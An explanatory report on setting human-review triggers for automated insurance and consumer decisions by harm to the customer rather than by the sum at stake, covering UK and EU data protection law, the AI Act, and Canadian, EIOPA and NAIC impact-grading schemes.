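# When a human should review an automated decision: setting the trigger by harm to the customer instead of the sum of money

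## Why the sum at stake is a poor test of who needs a human reviewer

Insurers, banks, energy suppliers and other consumer businesses use software to decide many cases, such as whether to pay a claim, release a payment, open an account or lend. An automated decision is one that software makes about a person and applies without a human considering the case. A firm that wants a human to consider some cases writes review triggers, which are rules that send those cases to an employee before the decision takes effect.

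Insurers usually require human review when the sum at stake exceeds a set amount, known as the monetary threshold. This is a sensible way to limit the insurer's loss on a single claim, but it is a much weaker guide to how badly a decision could harm the customer, because losing £200 is a nuisance for one household and leaves another unable to heat its home.

### One claim, from report to payment

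On 23 December 2016, a customer of Lemonade, an American online insurer, reported the theft of a $979 parka. According to Claims Journal (2017), which retold the company's own account, Lemonade's claims software took three seconds to compare the report with the policy, run 18 anti-fraud algorithms on it, approve the claim, send payment instructions to the bank and notify the customer that the claim was paid and closed. The industry calls this straight-through processing, which means handling a case from receipt to outcome with no human step.

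Insurance Post's *Pop goes the bad rep* cautioned at the time that three seconds was probably far from the norm. Instant handling has since become common for some products. Lemonade told Claims Journal (2025) that it handles well over half of its pet claims instantly. Other insurers are further behind. Fiedler (2026), in *Schadenmanagement*, reports a German survey from spring 2026 in which many insurers automated 10 to 30% of their standard claims, and 58% of companies wanted to reach at least 50% by 2030. The staff surveyed expected the most from artificial intelligence in small claims.

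Curacel's *What Is Straight-Through Processing for Insurance Payouts?*, a guide from a seller of claims software, describes a process that considers the sum at one step. The system first collects a short form and photographs, checks that the policy is active and covers the loss, and looks for inconsistencies or a repeat claim. If these checks find no problems and the amount claimed is under a set limit, the software approves it. Otherwise, the claim goes to a person. A $500 limit would have sent the parka claim to an employee's queue without any change in the customer, coat or evidence. Shipped Suite's *Claim Auto-Approval*, the documentation for a system that handles delivery claims, lists the claim's value first among its checks.

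In both of these designs, a case that fails a check goes to a person and is never refused automatically. According to Insurance Post, Lemonade said its own software works the same way, either paying the claim or calling in an employee. But a firm can also let software refuse a claim, reduce it or leave it waiting. The review trigger then determines whether anyone looks at the case before the customer gets the bad news.

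### Where the limits come from

Monetary limits on settling claims predate automated decisions. In PropertyCasualty360's *Bring empathy to claims* (2015), a former claims adjuster, whose job was to investigate and settle claims, recalls carrying blank drafts and having authority to settle up to a dollar limit. The company wanted to settle with claimants out of court, and the limit capped what each adjuster could spend doing so. *Peer Dialogues* (2018), from Sedgwick, a company that administers claims for employers and insurers, describes settlement authority as a financial control meant to stop firms from settling claims for more than their true value.

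The limits on adjusters' authority rise with seniority. Insight Global's *Auto Property Claims Adjuster*, an advertisement for a junior post in Illinois, mentions authority of typically up to $5,000 for liability claims. According to Property Insurance Coverage Law's *Adjuster authority in insurance claims*, a blog post by a lawyer for policyholders, new adjusters may start with a few thousand dollars and experienced ones may reach $20,000 to $50,000. Anything larger almost always goes to a supervisor, a manager or a committee. HMRC's *VATINS5550*, a page of the UK tax authority's manual, describes the same arrangement for an outside loss adjuster hired by an insurer, who has to refer a claim back to the insurer once it exceeds the monetary limit.

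Insurers write these limits into their claims manuals, and claims systems enforce them through the payment permissions attached to each employee's role, as Property Insurance Coverage Law explains. A firm that gives a junior handler's work to software therefore already has a limit it can apply to the software. InsurTech Insights' *Juggling act part 1* gives US$10,000 as an example of the amount above which insurers escalate every claim to a supervisor.

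Insurers usually keep the exact figures confidential, but two in Australia have each published one. CGU (2023) told brokers that it was giving its loss adjusters delegated authority of up to $100,000 so that they could approve claims themselves and speed up repairs. That limit applies to human adjusters and reflects how much of its money the insurer trusts them with.

Allianz published a far smaller figure, a maximum of AU$500 per claim, for a system of AI agents, programs that each carry out one task in a longer process. *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes this system, Project Nemo, which Allianz launched in Australia in July 2025 for claims for food that spoils in a power cut. In its example, a customer claims AU$250 after a storm. A planning agent starts the work and a security agent monitors the data. Other agents check the cover, compare the claim with the weather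 records, look for signs of fraud and calculate the payment. An audit agent then writes a summary for an employee, who reviews it and decides on the payment. The steps before this review take less than five minutes.

Nemo is therefore not automated decision-making in the strict sense, since a person considers every claim. The AU$500 limit only determines which claims the agents may prepare. This leaves open whether an employee given a ready-made summary has the time and information to disagree with it. The limit's role is easy to misread when a firm quotes it, and the figure means little unless one knows what happens to the claims on either side of it.

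### Two claims and a £5,000 threshold

Two invented claims show how a monetary threshold can overlook differences between customers. An insurer's software can pay or refuse claims, and a person reviews only those above £5,000. An 82-year-old claims £200 for a boiler repair in January, and a household with savings claims £9,000 for jewellery. Under this rule, only the jewellery claim goes to a human reviewer.

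| | Boiler claim | Jewellery claim |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | 82-year-old, in January | Household with savings |
| Sum claimed | £200 | £9,000 |
| Does a person review it? | No | Yes |
| Cost if the insurer pays an invalid claim | £200, to the insurer | £9,000, to the insurer |
| Cost if the insurer refuses a valid claim | The customer finds £200 or goes without heating | The household is £9,000 worse off but can meet its daily needs |

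An employee sees only the jewellery claim. If the software misreads the boiler policy, nobody at the firm notices before the refusal goes out.

Lowering the threshold does not solve the problem. To send the boiler claim to a person, the insurer would have to set the threshold below £200, which would also send every larger claim to a person and give up most of the automation. No threshold on the sum can select the boiler claim and leave the jewellery claim to the software, because the jewellery claim is for more money.

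The "sum" is also ambiguous, because it can mean the amount that the customer claims or the amount that the software proposes to pay. A handler's authority was traditionally a limit on payments. Under such a limit, a complete refusal counts as zero and never reaches the threshold, however large the claim. If the software cut the £9,000 jewellery claim to £4,500, the decision would also fall below the £5,000 threshold and would not be reviewed. If an insurer keeps a monetary threshold and lets software make adverse decisions (those that refuse, reduce, delay or withdraw something the customer asked for or already had), it should at least apply the threshold to the sum claimed.

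### Who bears which mistake

When an insurer pays a claim it does not owe, it recovers the loss over time from its other customers through premiums. Describing a tool that assists its claims handlers, Allianz links a lower risk of overpayment to better pricing for all customers. Each customer's share of the loss is small. If an insurer with 100,000 policies wrongly pays £9,000 for jewellery, the loss comes to 9p a policy, and for the boiler it comes to a fifth of a penny.

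One customer bears all the harm of a wrong refusal, while the insurer keeps the money unless someone challenges the decision. Ross, in *Insurance claims complaints*, a study in the sociology of law, observes that most claims are too small to be worth the cost of going to court, and that low-level employees such as insurance adjusters most often settle what a person's legal rights amount to in practice. He was writing about people with discretion and little supervision, but his point also applies to software that decides £200 claims without anyone checking them. It perhaps applies more strongly there, because a handler who speaks to the customer may at least hear that the heating is off.

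Refusals are also common enough to matter. UK insurers accepted 99% of motor claims but only 71% of home claims in 2024, according to Recamara's *FCA data reveals deep divide in insurance product value*, which draws on data from the regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). The FCA's *General insurance value measures data 2025* warns that firms report acceptance of home claims inconsistently, and a refused claim was not necessarily refused wrongly. Even so, an insurer that reviews only large sums could be leaving many refusals unexamined in home insurance, the setting for both invented claims.

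A monetary threshold suits wrong payments, because the damage is nearly equal to the sum paid. The damage from a wrong refusal also depends on what the customer needed the money for, how soon they needed it, and what other resources they had. The claim form records the sum but may not record any of these other factors.

### The case for keeping a monetary threshold

Insurers have good reasons to keep the threshold. It costs almost nothing to run, since the sum is already in the file and the insurer need not ask about anyone's health or finances. It leaves little to argue over, because people will agree on whether a claim exceeds £5,000. It is also easy to audit. Auditors often check whether someone with the right level of authority approved a payment, according to Property Insurance Coverage Law, and they can do so from the records alone. They cannot check a judgement about how badly a decision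 would hurt somebody with the same certainty.

Large sums often matter to customers too. Most households would feel the loss of £9,000; the invented household has savings so that a large loss does it little harm. In the German survey that Fiedler reports, 514 customers answered a question about handling a claim entirely digitally, without personal contact. Acceptance was 15% for losses under €100, 28% for €100 to €499, 19% for €500 to €999 and 12% above €1,000, while 26% rejected the process altogether. These shares add up to 100%, which suggests that each person named a single band, probably as an upper limit. On that reading, 74% would accept a fully digital process for the smallest losses and 12% for the largest, so customers do seem to care about the sum. But among people aged 65 and over, 45% rejected the process at any sum, and a monetary threshold cannot take account of that.

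The threshold has gaps even as a protection for the insurer. Sedgwick describes cases of examiners with authority up to $25,000 who settled many of their claims at $24,999, while some much larger claims languished. A fixed threshold encourages anyone who knows it to stay just below it. It also applies to one claim at a time, so if faulty software pays a thousand invalid claims of £200 each, the insurer loses £200,000 without any of them reaching the £5,000 threshold.

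Requiring a person to approve payments above a set sum is still worthwhile, because it limits the insurer's losses at little expense, and other policyholders benefit from that. But it does not protect the person making the claim, so it is a mistake to make it the only trigger for human review.

### What else can send a case to a person

Some insurers already sort claims by something other than money. CGU reserves its fast-track route for less complex claims that need no supplier or assessor. Suncorp, another Australian insurer, uses a system that determines liability for car accidents and refers onward any case it cannot decide with confidence. InsurTech Insights recommends checking only the claims that deviate from a predefined pattern. These rules should be better than the sum at finding cases that the software is likely to get wrong, but they are not designed to find the cases in which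 a mistake would do the most harm. For example, a claim for a broken boiler in January is simple and typical, and software may refuse it with complete confidence even if the customer is left without heating.

Three facts about a case bear more directly on harm to the customer than the sum at stake does: whether the decision is a refusal, whether the customer is vulnerable, and whether fraud is suspected. A firm can use them alongside a harm grade, a rating of how badly a wrong decision would affect the customer.

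When a refusal is mistaken, the customer bears the loss, whatever the sum. Lemonade (2021) promised never to let AI reject a claim automatically. Quebec has a related rule for human handlers. Under ChAD's *The responsibilities of claims adjusters supervising non certified personnel* (2025), guidance from the province's professional body for damage insurance, a certified adjuster must review an uncertified colleague's file when the client disagrees with the proposed settlement.

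A customer is vulnerable when personal circumstances make them especially likely to be harmed by a firm's decision or conduct. Vulnerability can justify human review even when the software would approve the claim, for instance if payment would come too late. The consultancy EY argues more broadly, on commercial grounds, that insurers able to process nearly all claims without human contact should not assume that they ought to, especially after accidents, injuries and damage to a home.

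Suspicion of fraud is usually recorded in the file as a fraud flag, a system's signal that a case resembles fraud. Even without a finding of fraud, a flag can delay an honest customer's money and put them under investigation. At Lemonade, human investigators review claims that facial recognition flags as coming from one person under several identities.

If the software proposed to refuse the boiler claim, an employee would review it for that reason alone. If the software only left the claim in a queue over a cold weekend, the customer's vulnerability would have to trigger the review.

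## Which decisions the law already sends to a human

When software alone refuses a £200 boiler claim, UK law will usually let the customer demand a human review, whatever monetary threshold the insurer has set. Before a firm designs its own review triggers, it should list every outcome its software can produce and mark those where the law leaves it no choice. The law bars software from making some decisions alone, and allows it to make many more only if the customer can get a human review afterwards.

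Until 5 February 2026, Article 22 of the UK GDPR, the country's general data protection law, barred firms from leaving significant decisions about people to software, with narrow exceptions. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D, which let firms automate most of these decisions if they put safeguards in place. The regulator describes the result as "a right of challenge with safeguards", according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* notes that the new articles do not apply to earlier decisions. A refusal sent in January 2026 therefore still comes under the old rule.

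That regulator was the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) until 30 September 2026, when the new Information Commission took over its functions. The government announced the change in *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). Most of the practical detail comes from the draft guidance on the new articles that the ICO published on 31 March 2026.

### What counts as a decision

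Articles 22A to 22D apply when a system makes a significant decision about a person and no human takes a meaningful part in it. The Act does not define "decision". The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) says that a decision involves some evaluation or analysis of personal information (ADM means automated decision-making). Software that only applies a rule set by a human does not make a decision. For example, a till that accepts only certain payment cards is carrying out a decision the business already made. A lettings platform does make a decision when its software weighs someone's letting history, landlord ratings and payment behaviour and then blocks a lease.

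Insurance claims can fall on either side of this line. Software that rejects a claim because the policy ended a year ago is close to the payment-card example. Software that compares a photograph of the boiler with its service history, and decides that the owner neglected it, is evaluating that customer's case. A firm should be wary of applying the payment-card example far beyond cases like the first, because a long enough chain of simple rules can add up to an evaluation of the claim.

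### A test of effect, with no minimum sum

Under Article 22A, a decision is significant if it has a legal effect on the person or "a similarly significant effect". None of the four articles mentions an amount of money.

A legal effect is a change to someone's legal status or rights. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) gives cancelling a contract as an example under the equivalent EU test, which would include cancelling an insurance policy. For the other kind of effect, the ICO tells firms to consider how much a decision affects a person's finances, health, housing, work or access to essential services, among other things. Under finances, it lists creditworthiness, access to a bank account and the denial of insurance.

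The draft also states that a decision with little impact on most people could be significant for someone at risk. In law, the sum is only evidence of the effect, so the £200 boiler refusal may be significant for the 82-year-old but not for a household with savings.

The effect does not have to be bad either. The same Act's separate rules for law enforcement cover only legal and similarly significant effects that are "adverse", but Article 22A omits that word. An automatic loan approval can also be significant, since it puts the customer in debt. A firm that sends every refusal to a person may therefore still owe the safeguards to customers whose applications its software approved.

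The list of marked decisions will need revisiting because Article 22D lets ministers specify, by regulations that Parliament must approve, which decisions have a similarly significant effect and what counts as meaningful human involvement.

### When the firm cannot tell who would be badly affected

A test that depends on each person's situation is awkward for a firm that decides thousands of similar cases and knows little about the people involved. The ICO says a firm should apply the safeguards to all its decisions unless it is confident that it can accurately separate the people who will be significantly affected from those who will not.

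Suppose an insurer's software refuses 10,000 small claims a year, and 500 of those refusals would seriously affect the customer. If the insurer tries to identify those 500 and finds only 400, the other 100 customers get a refusal letter that doesn't mention their right to a human review. Giving the safeguards to all 10,000 means that every letter mentions this right and every customer who asks gets a review. If 3% ask, the insurer carries out 300 reviews. The draft does not ask for a person to check all 10,000 refusals before they go out, which would be far more work.

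The advice also benefits customers, because an insurer that gives everyone the same rights doesn't need to ask every claimant about their health and savings to work out who qualifies.

This advice is still a draft. The consultation closed on 29 May 2026, and Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026) reported that the regulator meant to publish the final version over the summer. The ICO's *Technology*, a timetable of guidance in preparation, gives winter 2026 instead. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising, still listed the guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming on 13 November 2026. According to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), the finished guidance will feed into a statutory code of practice, which Arnold & Porter do not expect to take effect before 2027. The regulator could still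 change its advice, but Articles 22A to 22D already bind firms.

### Whether a person took part in time

A decision is solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved in taking it. Broadly, the ICO expects someone with the competence and authority to change the outcome to assess the individual case before the firm applies the decision. Designing the system does not count, because it happens before anyone makes a claim, and neither does entering the data the software uses to decide. Checking a sample of cases leaves the cases outside the sample without human review.

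Under Article 22A, the firm must also consider how far the decision relies on profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour. According to the ICO, this is because profiling is often so complex that reviewers struggle to explain or challenge its results. For example, an employee who sees only "high risk: 87" has little to review.

This part of the test matters more than the small number of openly automated decisions suggests. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), an assessment of the draft's likely costs and benefits, cites Bank of England figures for 2024: 75% of UK financial firms used AI, 55% of their AI applications involved some automated decision-making, and only 2% were fully autonomous. Nearly all of these applications therefore involved a person, and their legal position depends on what that person does. The assessment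 also notes that many organisations describe their systems as "decision support" instead of automated decision-making. The label does not determine whether the rules apply, because a decision can involve a human and still fall under them, as the law firm Hunton observes in *UK ICO Publishes Report on Data Protection Expectations for AI-Enabled Online Advertising*.

### What the customer can ask for afterwards

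When software alone makes a significant decision about a customer, Article 22C requires the firm to give the customer information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention, and contest the outcome.

The firm has to give the customer information about the particular decision. Under the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), it cannot simply repeat its privacy notice. It should explain which factors contributed, whether it used profiling and whether another organisation's data influenced the result. If it refused the boiler claim because a service record was missing, the letter should mention this so the customer can send the record in. A customer who writes to complain is usually using the other three safeguards at once, by making representations, asking for human intervention and contesting the decision.

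The firm must act on the request without undue delay and within one month. It can take up to two further months if the request is complex or the person has made several. An insurer that took four weeks to review a claim for a broken boiler in January might well breach the duty to act without undue delay. But even a prompt review starts only after the customer has read the refusal, doubted it and written back, and a customer who assumes the insurer is right will never ask for one.

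The ICO uses "human involvement" for a person's part in making the decision and "human intervention" for a review the customer requests afterwards.

| | Review before the decision | Review on request |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | The firm, through a review trigger | The customer |
| ICO's term | Human involvement | Human intervention |
| Legal effect | If meaningful, takes the decision outside Articles 22A to 22D | Provides one of the four safeguards; the original decision was still solely automated |
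| Time limit in these articles or the ICO's draft | None | One month, or three in some cases |
| The customer's position meanwhile | Waiting for an answer | Living with the refusal |

Spot checks do not meet either of these duties. They leave some decisions without any human involvement, and they do not count as human intervention because the customer does not start them. A firm may still have good reasons to sample its decisions.

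### How a trigger changes the customer's rights

A review trigger therefore affects whether Articles 22A to 22D apply to a decision, as well as who does the work. Under the invented insurer's £5,000 threshold, a person reviews the £9,000 jewellery claim, and if that review is meaningful, the Articles no longer apply. The boiler claim meets no trigger, so its refusal remains solely automated, and the customer keeps the right to human intervention if the refusal affects them significantly. The firm needs a working way for customers to ask for a person in such cases.

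The insurer therefore has to know which route each case took. The ICO advises firms to record how a human was involved, and without a record the insurer cannot show that a particular refusal had a reviewer. If the employee who "reviewed" the jewellery claim approved the software's proposal without considering it, the decision was solely automated, and a letter that left out the customer's rights was unlawful. It would be safer to offer a human review in every refusal letter, including those that follow a human decision, though the insurer would then have to review some cases twice.

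A trigger can also send a case to a human too late. If software holds a payment and then passes the case to an employee, the hold takes effect before anyone reviews it. The ICO says that an automated freeze on a bank account for suspected fraud may itself be a significant decision. If an employee later decides whether there was fraud, that does not count as human involvement in the freeze. A firm should list the hold and the final decision separately.

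### Decisions that UK firms may not leave to software

Article 22B keeps two prohibitions, one of which restricts significant decisions that use sensitive data, such as health information. This restriction complicates any trigger based on vulnerability.

The other concerns the firm's legal ground for using personal data. Firms commonly rely on "legitimate interests", which requires them to weigh their own interests against the effect on the person. The 2025 Act added a ground called "recognised legitimate interest", for purposes approved in advance as being in the public interest, and a firm that uses it can skip the weighing. Those purposes include preventing crime and safeguarding vulnerable people, so the new ground is likely to appeal to a firm building triggers for fraud or vulnerability. But if a firm relies on it even partly for the data behind a significant decision, software may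 not take that decision alone. An insurer that screens claims for fraud on this ground must involve a person before it refuses one. It can avoid the prohibition by relying on ordinary legitimate interests instead, but then it must do the weighing.

### The stricter rule in the European Union

The EU GDPR still has the rule that the UK gave up. Article 22 covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. A firm may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has given explicit consent. As Rijo explains, a firm that relies on contract or consent must also let the customer obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. In 2017, the EU's data protection authorities interpreted the article as a prohibition, which binds firms even if no customer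 objects.

A UK insurer can thus automate the boiler refusal and offer a review afterwards, while an insurer in the EU must first find an exception that fits. The contract exception is the obvious candidate, but it is debatable whether automation is "necessary" for a decision that an employee could take in ten minutes. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a package of amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus, that would have let firms use the contract exception even where a human could have taken the decision. Rijo writes that the Commission "tried to change" the reading of Article 22 as a prohibition, and his October 2026 account still sets out the original article. A firm should plan on the original rule unless an amendment takes effect.

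The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for making fully automated decisions about its drivers and for telling them too little, according to the European Data Protection Board's notice *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers. Uber's software had temporarily deactivated accounts on suspicion of fraud or because of low customer ratings, and it made some of the low-rating deactivations permanent. Drivers lost their Uber income while their accounts were deactivated.

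Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling. Nairametrics' *Uber hit with $966 million fine over automated driver suspensions* (2026) reports that the company calls the fine disproportionate and says it ended the fraud process in 2021 and the ratings-based deactivations in 2022. The case shows that a regulator may count a temporary suspension based only on suspicion as a significant decision. But it concerned people's livelihoods, so a regulator might not treat a delayed insurance payment as seriously.

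### Scores bought from another company

Many firms make decisions with the help of a score that someone else has calculated. On 7 December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit bureau whose scores lenders used when deciding whether to lend. The court held that producing the score can itself be an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it, as Rijo recounts. Article 22 then applies to the bureau as well as to its clients.

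The judgment's reasoning could extend to a fraud score that an insurer buys from a supplier. If a claims handler almost always refuses a claim when the score is high, the real decision may have been made when the supplier's software produced the score. Sending such cases to the handler would then achieve little unless the handler can see the basis for the score and is free to depart from it. The judgment does not bind UK courts because it came after Brexit, though the duty in Article 22A to consider profiling suggests a similar approach.

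In another case, on 27 February 2025, the court held that firms must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied to a person's data. According to Rijo, a firm that considers its method a trade secret cannot refuse to answer on that ground alone and must put the claim to the authority or court. An insurer that buys a score should therefore make sure before signing that the supplier will explain the score.

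### What the AI Act adds in credit and insurance

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems by the risk of their intended use. Annex III lists the high-risk uses. Point 5 includes assessing individuals' creditworthiness or setting their credit score, as well as risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance.

The list omits home, motor and travel insurance, and it omits claims handling for every kind of insurance. So neither the boiler claim nor the jewellery claim would involve a high-risk system under point 5, however badly a refusal might affect the customer.

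The exception for fraud detection in point 5 applies only to the entry on credit, which leaves out AI systems "used for the purpose of detecting financial fraud". The entry on life and health insurance has no such exception, although people often describe fraud detection as exempt from the high-risk rules altogether. A tool that looks for fraudulent claims still falls outside point 5, since claims handling is not on the list. A tool that rates life insurance applicants as likely fraudsters is harder to classify, because an insurer might use its output to assess risk.

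The exception applies only to the AI Act's high-risk category. It does not affect Article 22 of the GDPR, under which the Dutch authority fined Uber partly for deactivating accounts on suspicion of fraud. A bank that has confirmed its fraud software is not high-risk still has to check whether the software makes significant decisions without human involvement.

High-risk status would not in itself require a person to review each case either. The Act requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, and the firms that use them to assign competent staff to do so. This oversight can mean monitoring the system and stopping it when it goes wrong, without approving every loan.

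These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law, which entered into force that month, had postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A lender in the EU therefore has until December 2027 to prepare for the high-risk rules, but Article 22 already applies to its automated refusals.

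## How to grade the harm of a wrong decision

Under UK law, an automated decision either affects someone significantly or does not. An insurer that has to choose which claims its employees review first needs a finer measure. A month without a car and a week without heating in January might both be significant, but the week without heating is usually worse and should be graded as more harmful.

The insurer should grade how much harm the customer would suffer if the outcome its software is about to apply were wrong. Wrongly paying the 82-year-old's £200 boiler claim would do the customer almost no harm, but wrongly refusing or delaying it could leave them without heating. The same claim therefore gets a low grade for payment and a high one for refusal or delay. The insurer considers how likely the software is to be wrong separately, when it turns the grades into a threshold.

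### Seven questions about the customer

The first question is how severe the loss would be if the wrong decision stood. That depends on both the sum and what the customer needed the money for.

Whether the firm can undo the harm is a separate question from how long the harm lasts. A week without heating is short, but an illness that starts in that week may be permanent. A wrong entry on a credit record can last for years, although the lender could correct it in minutes once it admitted the mistake.

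Delay needs its own question because it can harm a customer before any refusal. A firm may take a month to answer a request for human intervention, so it is worth asking what a month without the money would do to this customer.

Dependence is greater when the customer has fewer alternatives. If a bank freezes an account, a customer with a second account can manage for a while, but a customer with only that one may be unable to buy food. Knock-on effects are further losses caused by the first, such as interest on an emergency loan or wages lost because the car is off the road.

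Finally, the harm depends on how easily the customer could contest the decision. A complaints procedure reduces the harm only for people who manage to use it. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed that departments ensure their routes of challenge are "timely, effective, and easy to access". An insurer can apply the same standard to an individual customer by checking whether the refusal letter gives the real reason and whether the customer could answer it without help.

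Three grades are enough for each question:

| Question | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| How severe is the loss? | The household can absorb it | It uses up savings or forces cutbacks | The customer loses heating, food, housing, medicine or work |
| Can the firm undo it? | Paying later puts it right | Paying later puts most of it right | No later payment puts it right |
| How long does it last? | Days | Weeks | Months or longer |
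| What does delay alone do? | The customer can wait a month | The customer can wait a week | The customer cannot wait more than a day or two |
| How far does the customer depend on the service? | Alternatives are easy to find | Alternatives cost money or effort | The customer has no alternative |
| What else follows? | Nothing much | Extra costs, such as borrowing | Illness, debt or loss of other services |
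| How hard is it to contest? | The customer knows the reason and can answer it | The customer needs evidence or help | The customer does not know the reason or cannot use the procedure |

The insurer can start with the highest answer on severity, delay and knock-on effects, since these describe what the customer would suffer. It then raises the grade by one step if at least two of the other four answers are high. This is safer than adding up all the answers, which can let several trivial answers outweigh a grave one. Other rules are possible, but any rule should prevent low answers to other questions from cancelling out a high answer on severity.

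### Canada's four impact levels

The Canadian government grades harm by adding up points. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies to systems that federal departments use to make decisions about people, or to help officials make them. It links the grade of harm directly to human review, but it does not bind private insurers.

| Level | Effects of the decision | Share of the maximum score | Who may make the final decision |
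|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none; reversible and brief | 0–25% | Software |
| II | Moderate; probably reversible and short-term | 26–50% | Software |
| III | High; difficult to reverse and ongoing | 51–75% | Only a person |
| IV | Very high; irreversible and perpetual | 76–100% | Only a person |

The level depends on the decision's effects on people's rights, health and economic interests, and on ecosystems. A department also needs approval from its deputy head to run a Level III system and from the Treasury Board to run a Level IV system.

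Canada's government amended the directive on 24 June 2025, according to its *Progress on AI in government*. The wording officials had proposed in November 2024 kept the requirement for a human to make the final decision at the upper levels. For the lower levels, it added that people should take part in quality assurance and be able to override the software.

A department finds its level by completing the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about how the department manages that risk. The risk answers are worth up to 169 points in total. Up to 52 of these come from the impact section, which covers topics including health, economic interests, reversibility and duration. Up to 55 come from the data section, which covers topics including personal information and security classification.

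Under this weighting, a system with the worst possible impact score and no points elsewhere would reach only 31% of the maximum. That is Level II, so software could make the final decision. In practice, a system that harmful would score points in other sections too, but it would need another 34 points to reach Level III.

A department can also lower a system's level by managing the risk well. If it earns at least 80% of the points for mitigation, it deducts 15% from its risk score. A system with 95 points (56%, Level III) would drop to about 81 (48%, Level II), and a human would no longer have to make the final decision. Some of the mitigation points are for useful measures, such as a procedure for challenging decisions, but consultation and good records do not make a wrong refusal any less harmful to the person refused. An insurer should grade the harm first and consider its safeguards separately.

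The assessment covers a whole system, so its answers describe the typical case. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* records officials' answers to an older version of the questionnaire for a system meant to reduce a backlog in Employment Insurance, the country's unemployment benefit. They said the effects of its decisions were reversible and most likely brief. Each of those answers added one point, while replacing a human decision added three. The answer about duration may well be accurate for most claimants, but it doesn't account for a claimant who has no savings and whose rent is due on Friday.

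### How insurance supervisors describe harm

EIOPA, the EU's insurance and pensions authority, addressed its *Opinion on AI Governance and Risk Management* (2025) to national supervisors. The opinion explains how existing insurance law applies to AI systems in insurance that the AI Act neither prohibits nor classes as high-risk, including the software handling the boiler claim. It creates no new requirements.

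EIOPA expects insurers to assess the likely impact of each system and then choose safeguards in proportion to it. For customers, the criteria include how many people the system affects, whether some of them are vulnerable, how far the system acts on its own, and what harm it could do to an individual. Insurers should also consider whether the type of insurance is compulsory or important for financial inclusion (people's ability to get and use basic financial services). This is close to the question of dependence, since a driver who cannot get compulsory motor insurance cannot legally drive.

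Alongside these criteria, EIOPA lists effects on the insurer, including its finances, legal obligations, business continuity and reputation. It does not assign points or levels to any of them, or explain how to weigh harm to a vulnerable customer against a weaker solvency ratio. An insurer could therefore follow the opinion and still focus mostly on the systems that handle the most money. The number of customers affected is also a poor guide to a single case, because a refusal harms a person just as much when few others are refused.

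In the United States, state insurance regulators work together through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). Under its model bulletin of December 2023, which states can adopt as their own guidance, insurers should match their controls to the risk for consumers, including the type and degree of potential harm. The draft examiner questions in the NAIC's *AI Systems Evaluation Tool Pilot* (2026) define the degree of harm as "the severity of adverse economic impact" on the consumer. Under the draft, an outcome is adverse only if the decision also violates a regulatory standard.

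This definition would miss most of the harm in the boiler claim. The £200 and the price of an electric heater are economic losses, but spending January in a cold house is not. If the insurer made an honest mistake that broke no insurance rule, even the £200 would not count.

Ten states agreed to pilot the tool between January and September 2026. Insurers report how many AI models they use in each part of the business, how many directly affect consumers, and how many could have a material financial impact. Examiners can then ask for details of the high-risk systems, but each insurer decides which systems count as high-risk. One suggested further question is how the insurer assesses a system's autonomy and reversibility.

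The American Council of Life Insurers argued that the tool should not cover an insurer's financial risk at all, because the 2023 bulletin concerned consumer outcomes. The NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026), the minutes of a meeting on 7 December 2025, records the regulators' replies. Daniel Mathis of Iowa said that financial examinations already cover how a company governs itself, which makes the two hard to separate. Matt Gendron of Rhode Island said that financial risk could not be separated from potential consumer harm. Karin Gyger, for the life insurers, suggested covering the treatment of consumers first and developing a separate financial tool later. NAIC staff said the drafters had considered splitting the tool later but kept a single one because regulators were short of resources.

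The financial questions remained. The NAIC scheduled revisions for September and October 2026 and planned for members to consider adopting the tool at their national meeting in November.

An insurer should record its own possible loss separately from the customer's harm grade. If it adds that loss to the grade, the £9,000 jewellery claim moves up the queue because of what it could cost the insurer, which brings back the monetary threshold. Gendron has a point about whole companies, since an insolvent insurer cannot pay anyone's claim, but no single household claim will make an insurer insolvent.

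### Whole systems and single cases

| Scheme | Main criteria | What it grades | Result of a high rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada: Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat | Rights, health, economic interests, reversibility, duration | A whole system | A person must make the final decision |
| EU: EIOPA | Customers affected, vulnerability, financial inclusion, the insurer's finances | A whole system | Stronger safeguards, in proportion |
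| US: NAIC | Economic harm to consumers, the insurer's finances | A whole system | Examiners may ask for details |
| UK: the ICO's draft guidance | Finances, health, housing, work, essential services | A single decision, if the firm can tell customers apart | The customer gets the safeguards in Article 22C |

Only the British test can produce different results for two customers of the same system, for example when software freezes both their bank accounts, as Inside Privacy notes. But the test has only two outcomes, so it can't be used to rank the cases that pass it.

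An insurer can still use the other schemes. It can start with a default grade for each combination of product and outcome, such as "refusal of a heating repair", much as a Canadian department grades a system. Facts about the individual case can then raise the grade. Canada's descriptions of reversibility and duration need little change to fit individual cases, since an employee can ask whether a particular refusal would be hard to reverse.

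### What a loss means at different incomes

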